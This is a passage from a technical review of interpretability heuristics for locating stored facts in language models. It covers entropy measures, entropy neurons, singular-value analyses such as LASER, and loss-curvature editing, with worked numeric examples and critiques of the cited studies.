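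Almost anything that changes steadily during training would produce correlations like these. The entropies of the attention weights and the predicted tokens also fell. The result also depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. At a quarter of the original rate, the early checkpoint improved by 21.6% and the final one by 22.6%, although their knowledge entropies had not changed.

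A better test is to change knowledge entropy directly. In the final checkpoint, Kim and colleagues scaled up the input weights of the less active half of each layer's neurons, to raise their average activations to the layer's mean or above. The modified model generally learned more and forgot less than the original. Making the same neurons even less active had the opposite effect. However, the model with increased activations still did worse than mid-training checkpoints with similar knowledge entropy, and scaling up the weights in the same way harmed earlier checkpoints.

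Kim and colleagues give a plausible mechanism. During training, the change to a neuron's value vector is proportional to the neuron's activation, so the value vectors of more active neurons change faster. If this is right, the experiment is evidence about which value vectors new information is likely to alter. It doesn't identify the neurons that store any fact the model already knows, which the study didn't try to do. Like variance, knowledge entropy also changes when one rescales neurons without changing the model's outputs.

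### Matrix entropy

Matrix entropy starts from a set of M hidden states. If these are the rows of a matrix Z, then ZZᵀ is the table of all their dot products with one another. Dividing by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) gives

K = ZZᵀ / tr(ZZᵀ)

S₂ = −log₂ tr(K²)

Since K is symmetric, tr(K²) is the sum of the squares of its entries. Two hidden states are enough to show how the score behaves.

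| The two hidden states | Entries of K | S₂ in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |
| Equal length, 60 degrees apart | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 0.68 |
| Equal length, orthogonal | 0.5, 0, 0, 0.5 | 1 |
| Lengths 10 and 1, orthogonal | 0.99, 0, 0, 0.01 | 0.03 |

M identical vectors give 0, and M orthogonal vectors of equal length give log₂ M. A closely related version applies the ordinary entropy formula to the eigenvalues of K, which are the shares of total energy along its principal directions. It has the same two extremes.

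The last row of the table matters most in practice. Its two vectors point in completely different directions, but the score is almost zero because one is much longer than the other.

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) used matrix entropy to study which layers give the most useful representations of a text. They tested every layer of several models on 32 tasks, such as grouping scientific papers by their titles and classifying customers' questions to a bank. An intermediate layer nearly always beat the last one, by 2% to 16% on average. In the model Pythia-410M, the entropy of a prompt's tokens dips in the middle layers, and layers with lower entropy tended to do better on the tasks. Some other measures, such as how sharply the hidden states turn from one token to the next, were more strongly associated with accuracy.

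This is a correlation across the layers of one small model, so it has the usual problem with depth. The tasks are also a poor test of factual recall, since sorting a bank customer's question into the right category doesn't require knowing facts such as where the Space Needle is. An earlier paper from the same group, *Does Representation Matter?* (2024), used a more relevant test. It found a correlation of −0.43 between layer entropy in Llama 3 and performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects and does require factual knowledge. But a correlation of that size would account for less than a fifth of the variance, and the comparison involved no intervention.

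The dip seems to have little to do with content. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, traced it to the massive activations on the first token. They proved that if the squared length of the first token's hidden state is c times the sum of the others' squared lengths, at least c/(c + 1) of the total energy lies in one direction. With c = 100 this is 99%, so the entropy must be close to zero, as in the last row of the table. In six models, the entropy dropped at the layers where the first token's hidden state suddenly grew.

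They then tested this in LLaMA3 8B by ablating what the first layer's MLP adds to the first token only. The entropy stayed at about 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. Some models, including Pythia-410M, develop massive activations in more than one stage, and in those models the dip disappeared only after they removed every stage.

This is strong evidence against using the dip to find facts. The first token in these experiments is a fixed marker for the start of the text. Tokens in these models receive information only from earlier tokens, so the marker's hidden state is the same whatever text follows. In Pythia-410M, the transition happened at layer 5 for every input. Searching for the layers with the lowest entropy would mostly find the layers where one vector has a very large norm.

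Consistent with this explanation, Skean and colleagues found that the outputs of attention and the MLP are only mildly compressed before the model adds them to the residual stream, and that most of the drop in entropy appears after the addition. They also found that repeating tokens within a prompt lowers the entropy of the middle layers, even though repetition doesn't change the facts stored in the model.

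### Llama and Qwen profiles

The shape of the profile also differs between models. In *Surfing the Activation Wave*, Goel, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) measured the eigenvalue version of matrix entropy in every layer of two recent models. They first discarded the 70% of tokens with the most certain next-token predictions, which made the scores vary less between prompts.

| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
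|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 32 | 36 |
| Early layers | High in the first layer, then a sharp drop | High, then a decline |
| Later peak | Around layer 26 or 27 | Layer 28 |
| Entropy of the best single layer | 0.718 | 0.469 |
| Entropy of the last layer | 0.530 | 0.044 |

Entropy has a peak about four-fifths of the way through both models. The models differ mainly after that peak. Llama's last layer keeps about three-quarters of the peak entropy, while Qwen's keeps less than a tenth. Llama's first layer has such high entropy that Goel and colleagues added a rule to consider only the second half of the network when choosing a single layer.

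Goel and colleagues wanted to speed up text generation with speculative decoding, in which a small draft model guesses several tokens ahead and a large model checks the guesses. The draft model receives hidden states from a few of the large model's layers. The researchers chose these layers by entropy, treating high entropy as a sign that a layer is informative. With Qwen, three layers with high joint entropy led to 4.29 accepted tokens per step in one setting, against 4.20 for the usual fixed choice and 4.04 for three layers with low entropy. With Llama, the entropy-based choice did slightly worse than the fixed one, 4.59 against 4.64.

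The best and worst sets of layers for Qwen both include the last layer, which has very low entropy by itself. It is useful in the best set presumably because it differs from the other two layers. A layer's own entropy is therefore a weak guide to what it contributes, even in the task the researchers designed the method for. Predicting the large model's next few tokens is also a different task from locating a fact.

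### Does low matrix entropy mark factual content?

In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) assume the opposite about entropy and connect it directly to facts. They write that low S₂ identifies "where factual content is most geometrically concentrated in the hidden space", and present this as background, citing work by Skean and colleagues. But that work measured the quality of text representations, so it doesn't establish anything about facts.

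On a related question, Peleg and colleagues tested whether S₂ differs between things a model knows and things it doesn't. They gave ten models 96 questions about Harry Potter and 100 questions about authors invented for a benchmark. For each question they averaged the hidden states over its tokens, then computed S₂ over the whole set of questions. Known material had lower entropy in all ten models, but the average gap was only 0.117 bits.

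The gap rose to 0.804 bits when they also wrote an anonymized version of each question, without the identifying names, and subtracted its hidden state from the original's. This likely helps in part because it removes whatever all the questions have in common. If every averaged hidden state includes the same large component from massive activations, the vectors all look nearly identical and S₂ is close to zero, whatever facts the model stores.

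The result is interesting as a test of whether a model has heard of something, but it needs caution for at least two reasons. Questions about Harry Potter share characters, places and vocabulary, so their hidden states may be similar partly for that reason. The comparison also used whichever layer gave the largest gap for each metric. A fixed layer at 80% of the model's depth worked about as well for most metrics, so a statistic was hardly needed to choose the layer. That depth is near the peak of matrix entropy in the two models that Goel and colleagues studied, although they measured it over tokens rather than questions.

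More importantly, the experiment compares two sets of questions at one layer, but the claim about where factual content is concentrated requires a comparison between layers. In their main experiments, Peleg and colleagues didn't ablate or edit the layer with the lowest entropy to check whether this damaged factual recall more than the same intervention at other layers. Computation at layer 10 could also produce a tight cluster at layer 25. At best, the evidence supports representational localization, meaning that some trace of whether the model knows the subject is readable at that layer.

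### Entropy-Lens

The remaining kind of entropy is that of next-token predictions. The logit lens converts the hidden state after a given layer into next-token probabilities, as if that layer were the last. *Entropy-Lens* (Ali, Caso and colleagues, 2026) computes the entropy of these probabilities at every layer and calls the resulting list an entropy profile.

Suppose the vocabulary contained only "Seattle", "Paris", "Rome" and "Tokyo". If the probabilities after layer 5 are 0.25 each, the entropy is 2 bits. If they are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 after layer 20, the entropy is 0.24 bits. Ali and colleagues interpret a rise in entropy as a growing set of candidate tokens, and a fall as a shrinking one. They checked this by counting how many of the most probable tokens it takes to reach 60% of the total probability. In four models, the rank correlation between changes in entropy and changes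 in this count was between 0.74 and 0.88.

Entropy profiles turned out to carry a good deal of information. A simple classifier, which labels each profile according to the most similar profiles it has already seen, could identify

- the model's family (GPT, Gemma, Llama or Qwen) and its rough size;
- whether the model was continuing a story, counting its words or identifying its main idea;
- whether the output was a poem, a scientific piece or a chat log;
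- to some extent, whether an answer to an MMLU question was right.

The classifier scored between about 95 and 99 for task and format, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, but only 67 to 74 for correct answers. None of these labels refers to a particular fact. The classifier did better with the whole profile than with part of it. For one Gemma model, the task score was 79 with only the middle layer and 90 with all the layers, so the useful information was not confined to one layer.

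For each MMLU question, Ali and colleagues also skipped the layers where entropy rose most, the layers where it fell most, or randomly chosen layers. In the Llama models, skipping the single layer with the largest rise reduced accuracy to chance. Layers with large rises also mattered more than those with large falls in most of the Gemma models, but in one the layers with large falls mattered more.

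This shows that changes in predicted entropy can pick out important layers, but losing a vital processing step would have the same effect wherever the facts are stored. The random baseline also doesn't control for depth, and Llama's entropy starts low and then rises, so the critical layer may often be an early one that everything later depends on.

In an appendix, Ali and colleagues suggest interpreting entropy profiles as showing how memorization is distributed over the layers. They describe this as a heuristic connection and don't test it. Low entropy means the model is confident, but it can be confident about something false. Suppose that in the four-city example the model wrongly gives "Paris" a probability of 0.97 and "Seattle" 0.01. The entropy is still 0.24 bits. The usual measure of how well a model has memorized a text uses the probability of the actual next word, which here gives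 −log₂ 0.01, or 6.6 bits, a very poor score.

### What stays the same when neurons trade places

The example with "Paris" and "Seattle" illustrates a limit of all three entropies. Entropy depends on the values of the probabilities but not on their order or what they refer to.

Suppose the shares for knowledge entropy are again 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and we swap the activations of neurons A and B, so that B is active on every input and A only on the text about the Space Needle. The shares become 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and the entropy is still 1.37 bits. Because no permutation of the neurons' activations changes the entropy, it describes how widely activity is spread but doesn't show which neuron is involved in which fact.

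The entropy formula uses a layer's activations but not its value vectors, so the stored fact can also change without changing the entropy. If we replace a value vector that promotes "Seattle" with one that promotes "Paris", the model's answer may change, but the layer's activations on the same text stay the same.

Matrix entropy has a similar symmetry. Rotating all the hidden states together changes their directions but preserves their dot products, so K and S₂ stay the same. Entropy-Lens likewise gives the same result when words swap probabilities. Ali and colleagues regard this as an advantage because a vocabulary has no natural order. It is an advantage for comparing models or tasks, but finding a fact requires knowing which word has which probability, and the entropy discards that information.

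A score for whole layers could help locate facts without identifying neurons, if the layers with low entropy happen to be the ones that store facts. The permutation argument doesn't rule this out, but nothing in the formula implies it, so experiments would have to show the link, and those done so far haven't.

One could also use the formula to measure how each neuron's activity is spread over texts. Neuron A would then score 2 bits, C would score 1 and B would score 0, so the lowest score would identify the most selective neuron. This score describes a particular neuron, but it has the same weakness as UnitMem when many texts mention the same fact.

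### Entropy neurons

The term "entropy neuron" refers to a neuron that changes the entropy of the model's predictions, not to one that such scores have identified as a place where facts are stored. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how entropy neurons do this.

These neurons are in the last layer. If v is the value vector of such a neuron and e is any word's output vector in the output matrix, e · v is close to zero, or at least nearly the same for all words. The neuron therefore has almost no direct effect on whether the model gives "Seattle" a higher probability than "Paris".

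The entropy neuron works indirectly. Adding v makes the hidden state longer, and just before computing the scores, the model shrinks the whole vector back to a standard size, including the part that determines the scores. Suppose the only candidates are "Seattle", with a score of 4, and "Paris", with a score of 2. The model gives them probabilities of about 88% and 12%. If the entropy neuron doubles the length of the hidden state, the scores become 2 and 1, and the probabilities become 73% and 27%. The entropy rises from 0.53 to 0.84 bits, but "Seattle" still ranks first.

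To confirm this, Stolfo and colleagues set neurons in the smallest GPT-2 model to their average activations and measured the effect on the prediction loss, then repeated the measurement with the rescaling factor held fixed. Holding it fixed made no significant difference for 100 random neurons, but for the six entropy neurons the effect on the loss became much smaller and in some cases almost vanished. They found neurons of the same kind in several other models, including LLaMA2 7B, where ablating them changed the model's confidence but rarely the word it predicted.

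The contribution score can also be misleading for entropy neurons. In GPT-2 they have unusually long value vectors, so they can score highly even though they favour no particular answer. Length isn't a reliable way to recognize them, however, because *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) found that entropy neurons in Llama-3-8B tend to have shorter value vectors than other neurons.

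Tighidet and colleagues studied what these neurons do when a prompt contradicts what the model has learned. A typical prompt states that Paris is the capital of Italy and then asks the model to complete "Paris is the capital of". The model can answer "France" from its weights, copy "Italy" from the prompt, or give some other answer. They set 12 entropy neurons in the model Phi-1.5 to their average activations and compared the results with those for 100 random sets of 12 neurons.

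After the ablation, the model switched to copying from the prompt in 2.5% of the cases where it had originally given some other answer, compared with 0.3% for the random sets. In one example, the model had originally answered from its weights that Kentucky's official language was English, but after the ablation it repeated the prompt's "Japanese". The total number of switches was in the top 1% of the random sets for Phi-1.5, but less unusual for Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B, at around the 91st and 92nd percentiles.

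So entropy neurons seem to somewhat influence whether a model relies on its weights or on the prompt. Shrinking all the scores can't change their order, so the switches probably occurred where two words were nearly tied and a small direct effect was enough to reorder them. If the neurons stored the facts, removing their influence should have made the model lose many of its learned answers, but 99.5% of the answers that Phi-1.5 had originally given from its weights still came from its weights after the ablation, almost the same as the 99.7% for random neurons.

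## Singular values of weight matrices

Unlike the activation and entropy scores, singular values depend only on the weights. Researchers have linked them to stored knowledge in incompatible ways. Some results suggest that knowledge is stored in the components with large singular values, and others suggest that it is stored in those with small ones. A third idea is that the layers that have learned the most have a recognizable overall pattern of singular values.

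### Singular value decomposition

Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

W = σ₁b₁a₁ᵀ + σ₂b₂a₂ᵀ + σ₃b₃a₃ᵀ + …

Each aᵢ is a direction in the input space and each bᵢ a direction in the output space. These singular vectors have length one, and the a's are at right angles to one another, as are the b's. The singular values σᵢ are never negative and are by convention ordered from largest to smallest. Each matrix bᵢaᵢᵀ takes the dot product of its input with aᵢ and multiplies bᵢ by the result. So W turns an input x into the sum of σᵢ(aᵢ · x)bᵢ over all i.

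This resembles the sum over neurons in an MLP, except that a singular direction usually mixes many neurons. An MLP also has at least two matrices, each with its own decomposition. The rows of the input matrix are the keys, and the columns of the output matrix are the value vectors.

The energy of a matrix is the sum of its squared singular values, which equals the sum of its squared entries. The top k components hold this share of it:

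(σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …)

If the singular values are 3, 2 and 1, the energies are 9, 4 and 1, so the first component holds 64% of the total and the first two hold 93%. The rank of a matrix is its number of nonzero singular values, and keeping the top k components gives the closest rank-k matrix to the original. This is why people compressing a model usually drop the components with small singular values.

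Roy and Vetterli proposed effective rank in 2007 as a measure of how many components a matrix uses in practice. It equals 2 to the power of H, where H is the entropy, in bits, of the singular values after each is divided by their sum. For singular values of 3, 2 and 1, the shares are 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17, the entropy is 1.46 bits and the effective rank is 2.75. Three equal singular values would give exactly 3. Matrix entropy is a similar measure computed on a set of hidden states instead of the weights.

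### LASER and the large singular values

Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, introduced LASER, or layer-selective rank reduction, which replaces only one weight matrix of a trained model with its top few components. They tried this on every type of matrix in GPT-J, which has 28 layers and 6 billion weights. They tested the model on CounterFact, a set of about 20,000 facts such as (Danielle Darrieux, mother tongue, French), each phrased in three ways.

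The best single change to GPT-J cut the rank of the last layer's MLP input matrix to 1% of its maximum of 4,096. Accuracy rose from 13.1% to 24.0% without further training, and reducing several layers at once added another 5.2 percentage points. Most of the gain came from facts that are rare in GPT-J's training data. Accuracy rose less in other models, from 35.6% to 37.6% in Llama 2 7B and from 17.3% to 19.3% in RoBERTa.

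Other results in the same paper make it unlikely that the facts are in the 1% of components that remained. Removing the layer completely could also work better than keeping the matrix at full rank, though not as well as the low-rank version. A model that recalls more facts without a layer must be getting most of them from somewhere else. Setting the smallest individual weights to zero, without SVD, produced a similar improvement. The best layer also changed with the task. In GPT-J it was layer 27 (the last, counting from zero) for CounterFact, layer 24 for judging whether claims are true, and layer 14 for guessing a person's gender from a biography.

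LASER isn't an unsupervised heuristic either, because Sharma and colleagues used accuracy on a fifth of the questions to choose the matrix and how far to reduce its rank. They say they make no claim about whether facts are stored locally.

Reducing GPT-J's MLP matrices harmed the model in the early layers but began to help around layer 20. Reducing early layers does harm because every later layer works with their output. To explain the benefit in late layers, Sharma and colleagues looked at questions that the model answered correctly only after the reduction. The original model had often answered these with a common word such as "the" or "of". When they kept only the small components instead, the model produced either common words or a wrong answer of the right type. They suggest that the small components of late layers contain conflicting answers, which combine with the large components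 to produce a generic word.

*Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (Chen, Bruna and Bietti, 2024) tested LASER on Pythia-1B with the prompt "Madrid is located in". The full model gave "the" a probability of 0.499 and "Spain" 0.079. LASER lowered "the" to 0.027 and raised "Spain" to 0.300. However, "the" was also a reasonable prediction, since the full model went on to write "the north of Spain". When the prompt was "Madrid is located in the country of", the full model predicted "Spain" without LASER. So the model could already recall the fact, and LASER mostly removed a competing word.

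Chen and colleagues found the same division of labour in a small two-layer transformer. In its training data, a trigger token was followed half the time by a token copied from earlier in the text and half the time by one fixed generic token. The second MLP learned the generic token. When they removed that MLP, the model gave the copied token a probability of about 0.98. They also proved, for a simplified memory with two inputs and no MLP, that training puts the generic answer in the smallest singular direction. These results show how removing components can improve factual answers even if those components contain a very common association, but they don't show that real models always arrange their weights this way.

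Results on compression point in the opposite direction from LASER's. *Beyond Variance*, a 2026 paper on knowledge-aware compression, found that standard SVD compression preserves a model's grammar but loses factual recall. Factual recall held up better when gradients were used to choose what to keep, especially under severe compression. The two findings are compatible because LASER reduces only a few matrices, chosen because reducing them helps, while compression has to reduce many. Together they make it hard to maintain that facts are stored in the large singular values.

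### Keeping 88% of the energy

The first reading assumes, more generally, that a component with little energy can't matter much. *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (Xu, 2025) provides a clear counterexample, although for learned algorithms rather than facts. Xu trained small transformers, with between 315,000 and 2.2 million weights, to do three kinds of arithmetic modulo 97, where only the remainder after dividing by 97 counts. All of the models learned the three tasks almost perfectly.

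Xu then took the change in each matrix since the start of training, kept only its top k singular components, and tested the model again. With 50 components per matrix, the truncated changes kept about 88% of their energy, but accuracy was still at chance, about 1% with 97 possible answers. With 64 components, accuracy ranged from 3% to 87%, depending on the model and the strength of weight decay. Recovering the algorithm generally took 80 to 100 components.

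This may be partly because Xu truncated all the matrices in the shared part of the network at once, so small errors could build up from one to the next. Factual recall may also tolerate more error than arithmetic, because a slightly wrong vector can still be closer to "Seattle" than to any other city. But the experiment shows that the share of energy kept is an unreliable measure of how much function has survived.

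### Small singular values

To judge whether a singular value is unusually small, we need to know the typical singular values of a random matrix. Suppose an m by n matrix, with n larger than m, has independent entries with standard deviation s. The Marchenko–Pastur law then puts nearly all the singular values between s(√n − √m) and s(√n + √m). For a 1,024 by 4,096 matrix, the range is 32s to 96s. Since weights start out random, values outside this range are a sign that training has changed the matrix. The lower limit is zero for a square matrix, so only non-square matrices, such as those in an MLP, can have values below the range.

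Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, found singular values both above and below the range in the MLP matrices of Pythia-410m. They sorted the singular values of each matrix into ten equal groups by size, set one group to zero in every matrix of a given type, and measured how much the model's perplexity rose. Removing the largest tenth raised perplexity the most. But in the MLP input and output matrices, removing the smallest tenth raised it more than removing groups from the middle.

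A component with a small singular value can still have a large effect, because its contribution to the output, σᵢ(aᵢ · x), also depends on the input. A component with a singular value of 0.1 contributes 5 if the input has a length of 50 in its direction, while one with a singular value of 3 contributes 3 if that length is 1. Staats and colleagues found that the input directions of unusually small singular values often line up with a principal direction of the layer's real inputs. In Pythia, this alignment appeared late in training.

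Staats and colleagues also tried to explain why LASER had found small components to be harmful. They fine-tuned the language model BERT on a set of yes/no questions. Removing the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning made little difference to the final accuracy, but removing it afterwards reduced accuracy steeply. They argue that small singular values matter mainly after fine-tuning, which Sharma and colleagues didn't do. This can't fully explain the difference, because small values also mattered in the Pythia model, which hadn't been fine-tuned. It seems more relevant that LASER changed a few selected late matrices and measured factual accuracy, while Staats and colleagues changed all layers and measured perplexity. Perplexity also got slightly worse with LASER, from 4.8 to 5.0.

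Neither perplexity nor the yes/no questions test recall of particular facts, so the study supports only the claim that small singular values can be important. They could be important for something other than storing facts, such as managing attention, which a 2024 study by Cancedda linked to weak directions in the embedding and output matrices.

### The shape of the spectrum

The overall pattern of a matrix's singular values, called its spectrum, can help show where training has had an effect, but it may not identify the layers where facts are stored. Staats and colleagues come closest to using the spectrum to find those layers. They found that removing the regions that deviate from the random pattern did the most damage, which makes deviation a useful sign of training's effect. However, some of the clearest deviations were in the matrices that compute attention queries. Later layers also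 tended to have more unusually large values, possibly because layers near the output receive stronger training signals. Ranking layers by deviation would therefore partly rank them by depth.

Effective rank has the same problem. Sharma and colleagues found that it is lower in GPT-J's later MLP matrices, which are also the ones where rank reduction helps. But they could usefully cut those matrices to a rank far below their effective rank. Effective rank also doesn't change with the task, while the best layer to reduce does.

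The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, also affects the spectrum. A recent optimizer called Muon replaces each update with one whose singular values are all about equal. In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that Muon produces weight matrices with flatter spectra than Adam, the usual choice. On a task that required knowledge, both optimizers learned the common items well, but Muon learned the rare ones better. A flatter spectrum may therefore indicate that a model has learned its facts more evenly. But two models can both know the common facts and have differently shaped spectra, so the shape alone doesn't show which layer stores them.

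Xu's experiments showed the reverse. The spectral entropy of the weight changes was about 0.87 at every strength of weight decay, yet accuracy after cutting to 64 components was around 70% with weak decay and around 5% with strong decay. Although the spectra had the same shape, the models trained with strong decay depended much more on the small components.

Luan, Xu and Xu (2026), in *Spectral Smoothing and Spiking Perturbations Reconfigure Capability Profiles and Selective Task Performance*, changed the shape directly. They kept all the singular vectors of the MLP matrices and replaced each singular value σ by

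σ(new) = g × (σ/g)^(1+α)

where g is the geometric mean of the matrix's singular values. A positive α makes the spectrum more peaked and a negative one makes it flatter. With singular values of 4 and 1, g is 2, and an α of 0.1 changes them to about 4.29 and 0.93. They applied this to the matrices they call up and down in every layer of five models. These are the average scores on MMLU-Redux, a revised version of the MMLU test:

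| Model | Flatter (α = −0.2) | Unchanged | More peaked (α = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.264 | 0.250 | 0.178 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.326 | 0.376 | 0.369 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.353 | 0.498 | 0.475 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.610 | 0.661 | 0.576 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.347 | 0.345 | 0.412 |

If facts were mainly in the large components, we might expect a more peaked spectrum to preserve them better than a flatter one. That happened in three of the models, but the flatter spectrum did better in the other two. Even the largest gain is doubtful as evidence about facts. The unchanged Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 0.345 on MMLU-Redux but 0.690 on the harder MMLU-Pro, so its low MMLU-Redux score was probably due largely to the format of its answers. The experiment also changed all layers together, so it can't distinguish between them.

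### The spectrum of loss curvature

The spectrum of loss curvature has a closer connection to facts than the singular values, which measure how much a matrix stretches its input. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) measured this curvature, which is how sharply the model's prediction loss bends when the weights move in a given direction.

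Earlier studies found high curvature around individual memorized examples, because a small change to the weights is enough to spoil an exact recitation. Averaging over many texts reverses this. If one direction in weight space has a curvature of 100 for one text in a thousand and zero for the rest, its average is 0.1, while a direction with a curvature of 1 for every text averages 1. The average spectrum therefore has directions the model uses all the time at the top and directions that matter for only a few specific texts at the bottom.

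Computing the curvature exactly would be impossible for a large model, so Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC:

1. Run about 20 million tokens of text through the model and record the inputs x to a weight matrix.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to the matrix's outputs.
3. Average xxᵀ and ggᵀ over all tokens, and find the principal directions of each average.
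4. Pair every output direction with every input direction. The estimated curvature of a pair is the mean squared gradient along the first times the mean squared input along the second.

They then edited two of the MLP matrices in layers 23 to 25 of OLMo-2 7B, which has 32 layers. They kept the highest-curvature pairs that together made up 60% of the total curvature, and removed the rest. Before the edit, the model reproduced 99.9% of a set of memorized passages word for word. Afterward, it reproduced 3.4%. The following table compares its accuracy on other tasks with that of a model edited using BalancedSubnet, which learns from memorized passages which weights to switch off.

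| Task | Original | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (facts from memory) | 0.807 | 0.598 | 0.779 |
| TriviaQA (facts from memory) | 0.780 | 0.648 | 0.766 |
| TriviaQA with a relevant Wikipedia page | 0.760 | 0.720 | 0.708 |
| OpenBookQA with the relevant fact supplied | 0.888 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 0.675 | 0.447 | 0.610 |

The model kept 74% to 86% of its original score on tests of facts from memory, 93% to 99% when the prompt supplied the information, and 95% to 106% on logical reasoning. The BalancedSubnet edit raised perplexity slightly more but left factual recall almost intact, which helps to rule out general damage as the cause of the lower recall. The low-curvature directions in these layers therefore seem to matter particularly for recalling facts, although arithmetic scores fell even more.

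Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It hardly changed for the largest cities of countries, but fell by 78% relative to the original for the chief executives of companies. LASER, in contrast, improved accuracy mostly on rare facts. The models and layers differ, but the contrast is a good reason not to treat "small components" as a single category, since a component can have a small singular value and high curvature, or the reverse.

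Merullo and colleagues also tried ordinary SVD truncation in layer 21. In the 7B model, it reduced recitation to 3.0%, about as well as the curvature edit, but they don't report its effect on the factual tests. In a model with 1 billion weights, it left 39.6% of memorized quotations intact, compared with 27.7% for the curvature edit. The singular directions didn't separate memorized from ordinary text in any consistent order. In the last layer, the top tenth responded 26% more strongly to memorized text, although one might have expected memorized text to depend on the small singular values.

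Computing curvature requires gradients because a weight matrix and its inputs don't determine how much its outputs matter. Two components can have the same singular value and receive equally strong inputs, while later layers rely on one and ignore the other. An unaltered forward pass gives the same activations either way, so the method has to work backwards from the loss. It needs no labels because it samples the next token from the model's own predictions. But it isn't strictly an unsupervised heuristic, and Merullo and colleagues used passages they knew to be memorized when they chose which layers to edit. It also describes facts only in bulk, and the spectrum doesn't show which of the removed directions the model needed for the Space Needle.

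### The same singular values with different facts

Singular values have a more basic limitation, which better experiments can't remove. Consider a matrix that does nothing except store n facts. Each key kᵢ represents a subject and relation, and each value vᵢ represents the object:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + vₙkₙᵀ

Wang, Zhang and colleagues use the form W = Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ, with keys kᵢ and values vᵢ, in their analysis of Muon. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) shows that gradient descent on a simplified layer produces a weighted version of this sum. If the keys are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and is at right angles to the others, and the values are too, then multiplying W by k₁ gives exactly v₁, because k₁ has a dot product of 1 with itself and 0 with every other key. The sum is then already a singular value decomposition, with every singular value equal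 to 1.

Now give every key the next key's value:

W′ = v₂k₁ᵀ + v₃k₂ᵀ + … + v₁kₙᵀ

Every fact is now wrong, but this is also a singular value decomposition, and all n singular values are still 1. The energy, the share of it in the top k components and the effective rank are therefore unchanged. The following table shows this for three landmarks, along with two smaller changes.

| Change | Space Needle | Eiffel Tower | Colosseum | Singular values |
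|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Seattle | Paris | Rome | 1, 1, 1 |
| All three reassigned | Paris | Rome | Seattle | 1, 1, 1 |
| Space Needle moved to Tokyo | Tokyo | Paris | Rome | 1, 1, 1 |
| Space Needle moved to Paris | Paris | Paris | Rome | 1.41, 1, 0 |

Only the last change affects the singular values, because it gives two keys the same value. The singular values become 1.41, 1 and 0, but moving the Colosseum to Paris instead would produce the same three numbers.

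The argument doesn't depend on the values being orthonormal. If only the keys are, then

WWᵀ = v₁v₁ᵀ + v₂v₂ᵀ + … + vₙvₙᵀ

The singular values of W are the square roots of the eigenvalues of this matrix, and the sum is the same whichever key each value belongs to. The singular values may no longer equal 1, but reassigning the values to different keys still doesn't change them.

The keys in a real model are not exactly orthogonal. Random vectors are nearly orthogonal, and Bietti and colleagues note that their dot products are typically around 1/√d in d dimensions, or 0.016 when d is 4,096. Related subjects probably have more similar keys than that. Reassigning the values can therefore shift the singular values somewhat, but the size of the shift depends on how similar the vectors are, and it doesn't identify which facts changed.

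There is also a limit on how far a single edit can move the spectrum. As *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020) explains, one can store a new association in a matrix by adding vkᵀ, and this leaves the others alone if k is orthogonal to their keys. Rank-one editing of language models uses updates of this general form. If Δ = vkᵀ is the edit, its norm ‖Δ‖ is the length of v times the length of k, and a standard result called Weyl's inequality says that for every i

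|σᵢ(W + Δ) − σᵢ(W)| ≤ ‖Δ‖

No singular value can move by more than the norm of the edit. A related result, due to Mirsky, is that the squares of all the shifts add up to at most ‖Δ‖². Changing the Space Needle's stored location from Seattle to Paris takes an edit with a norm of 1.41, and the shifts in the table are 0.41, 0 and −1, whose squares add up to about 1.17. In a matrix with thousands of singular values, an edit with a small norm can change a fact completely while barely changing the spectrum.

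The spectrum can't show which facts a layer stores, and it doesn't reliably show how many. In the idealized matrix, n facts give n nonzero singular values. But the link from "located in" to "the" would count in the same way as the link from the Space Needle to Seattle, and a random matrix has full rank before any training. The spectrum is also partly arbitrary, because rescaling neurons can change it, just as it changes their energy, without affecting the model's predictions.

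### What singular vectors can add

The reassigned facts differ in which input direction is paired with which output direction, so the singular vectors can carry content that the singular values can't. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) inspects this content by decomposing the matrix that converts the final hidden state into a score for every token. Each output direction of this matrix has one number per token, so sorting the numbers gives a list of the tokens that the direction promotes most. The method requires only the model's weights and vocabulary. Luan and colleagues also cite a 2022 analysis by Conjecture, in which the top singular directions of MLP and attention matrices in GPT-style models often corresponded to recognizable groups of related words.

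A group of related words is not yet a fact, however, and SVD doesn't tend to separate one fact from another. In the three-landmark matrix, all the singular values are equal, so the decomposition isn't unique. The input direction (k₁ + k₂)/√2 and output direction (v₁ + v₂)/√2 are as valid a pair of singular vectors as k₁ and v₁, and a computer could return either pair. The first pair mixes the Space Needle with the Eiffel Tower, and Seattle with Paris. When the singular values differ, the decomposition is essentially unique, but its input directions are still at right angles to each other, as are its output directions, even if the model's keys aren't. Finding out which of these directions the model uses for the Space Needle requires giving it a prompt about the Space Needle and measuring how its answer depends on them.

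## Causal tracing and attribution to neurons

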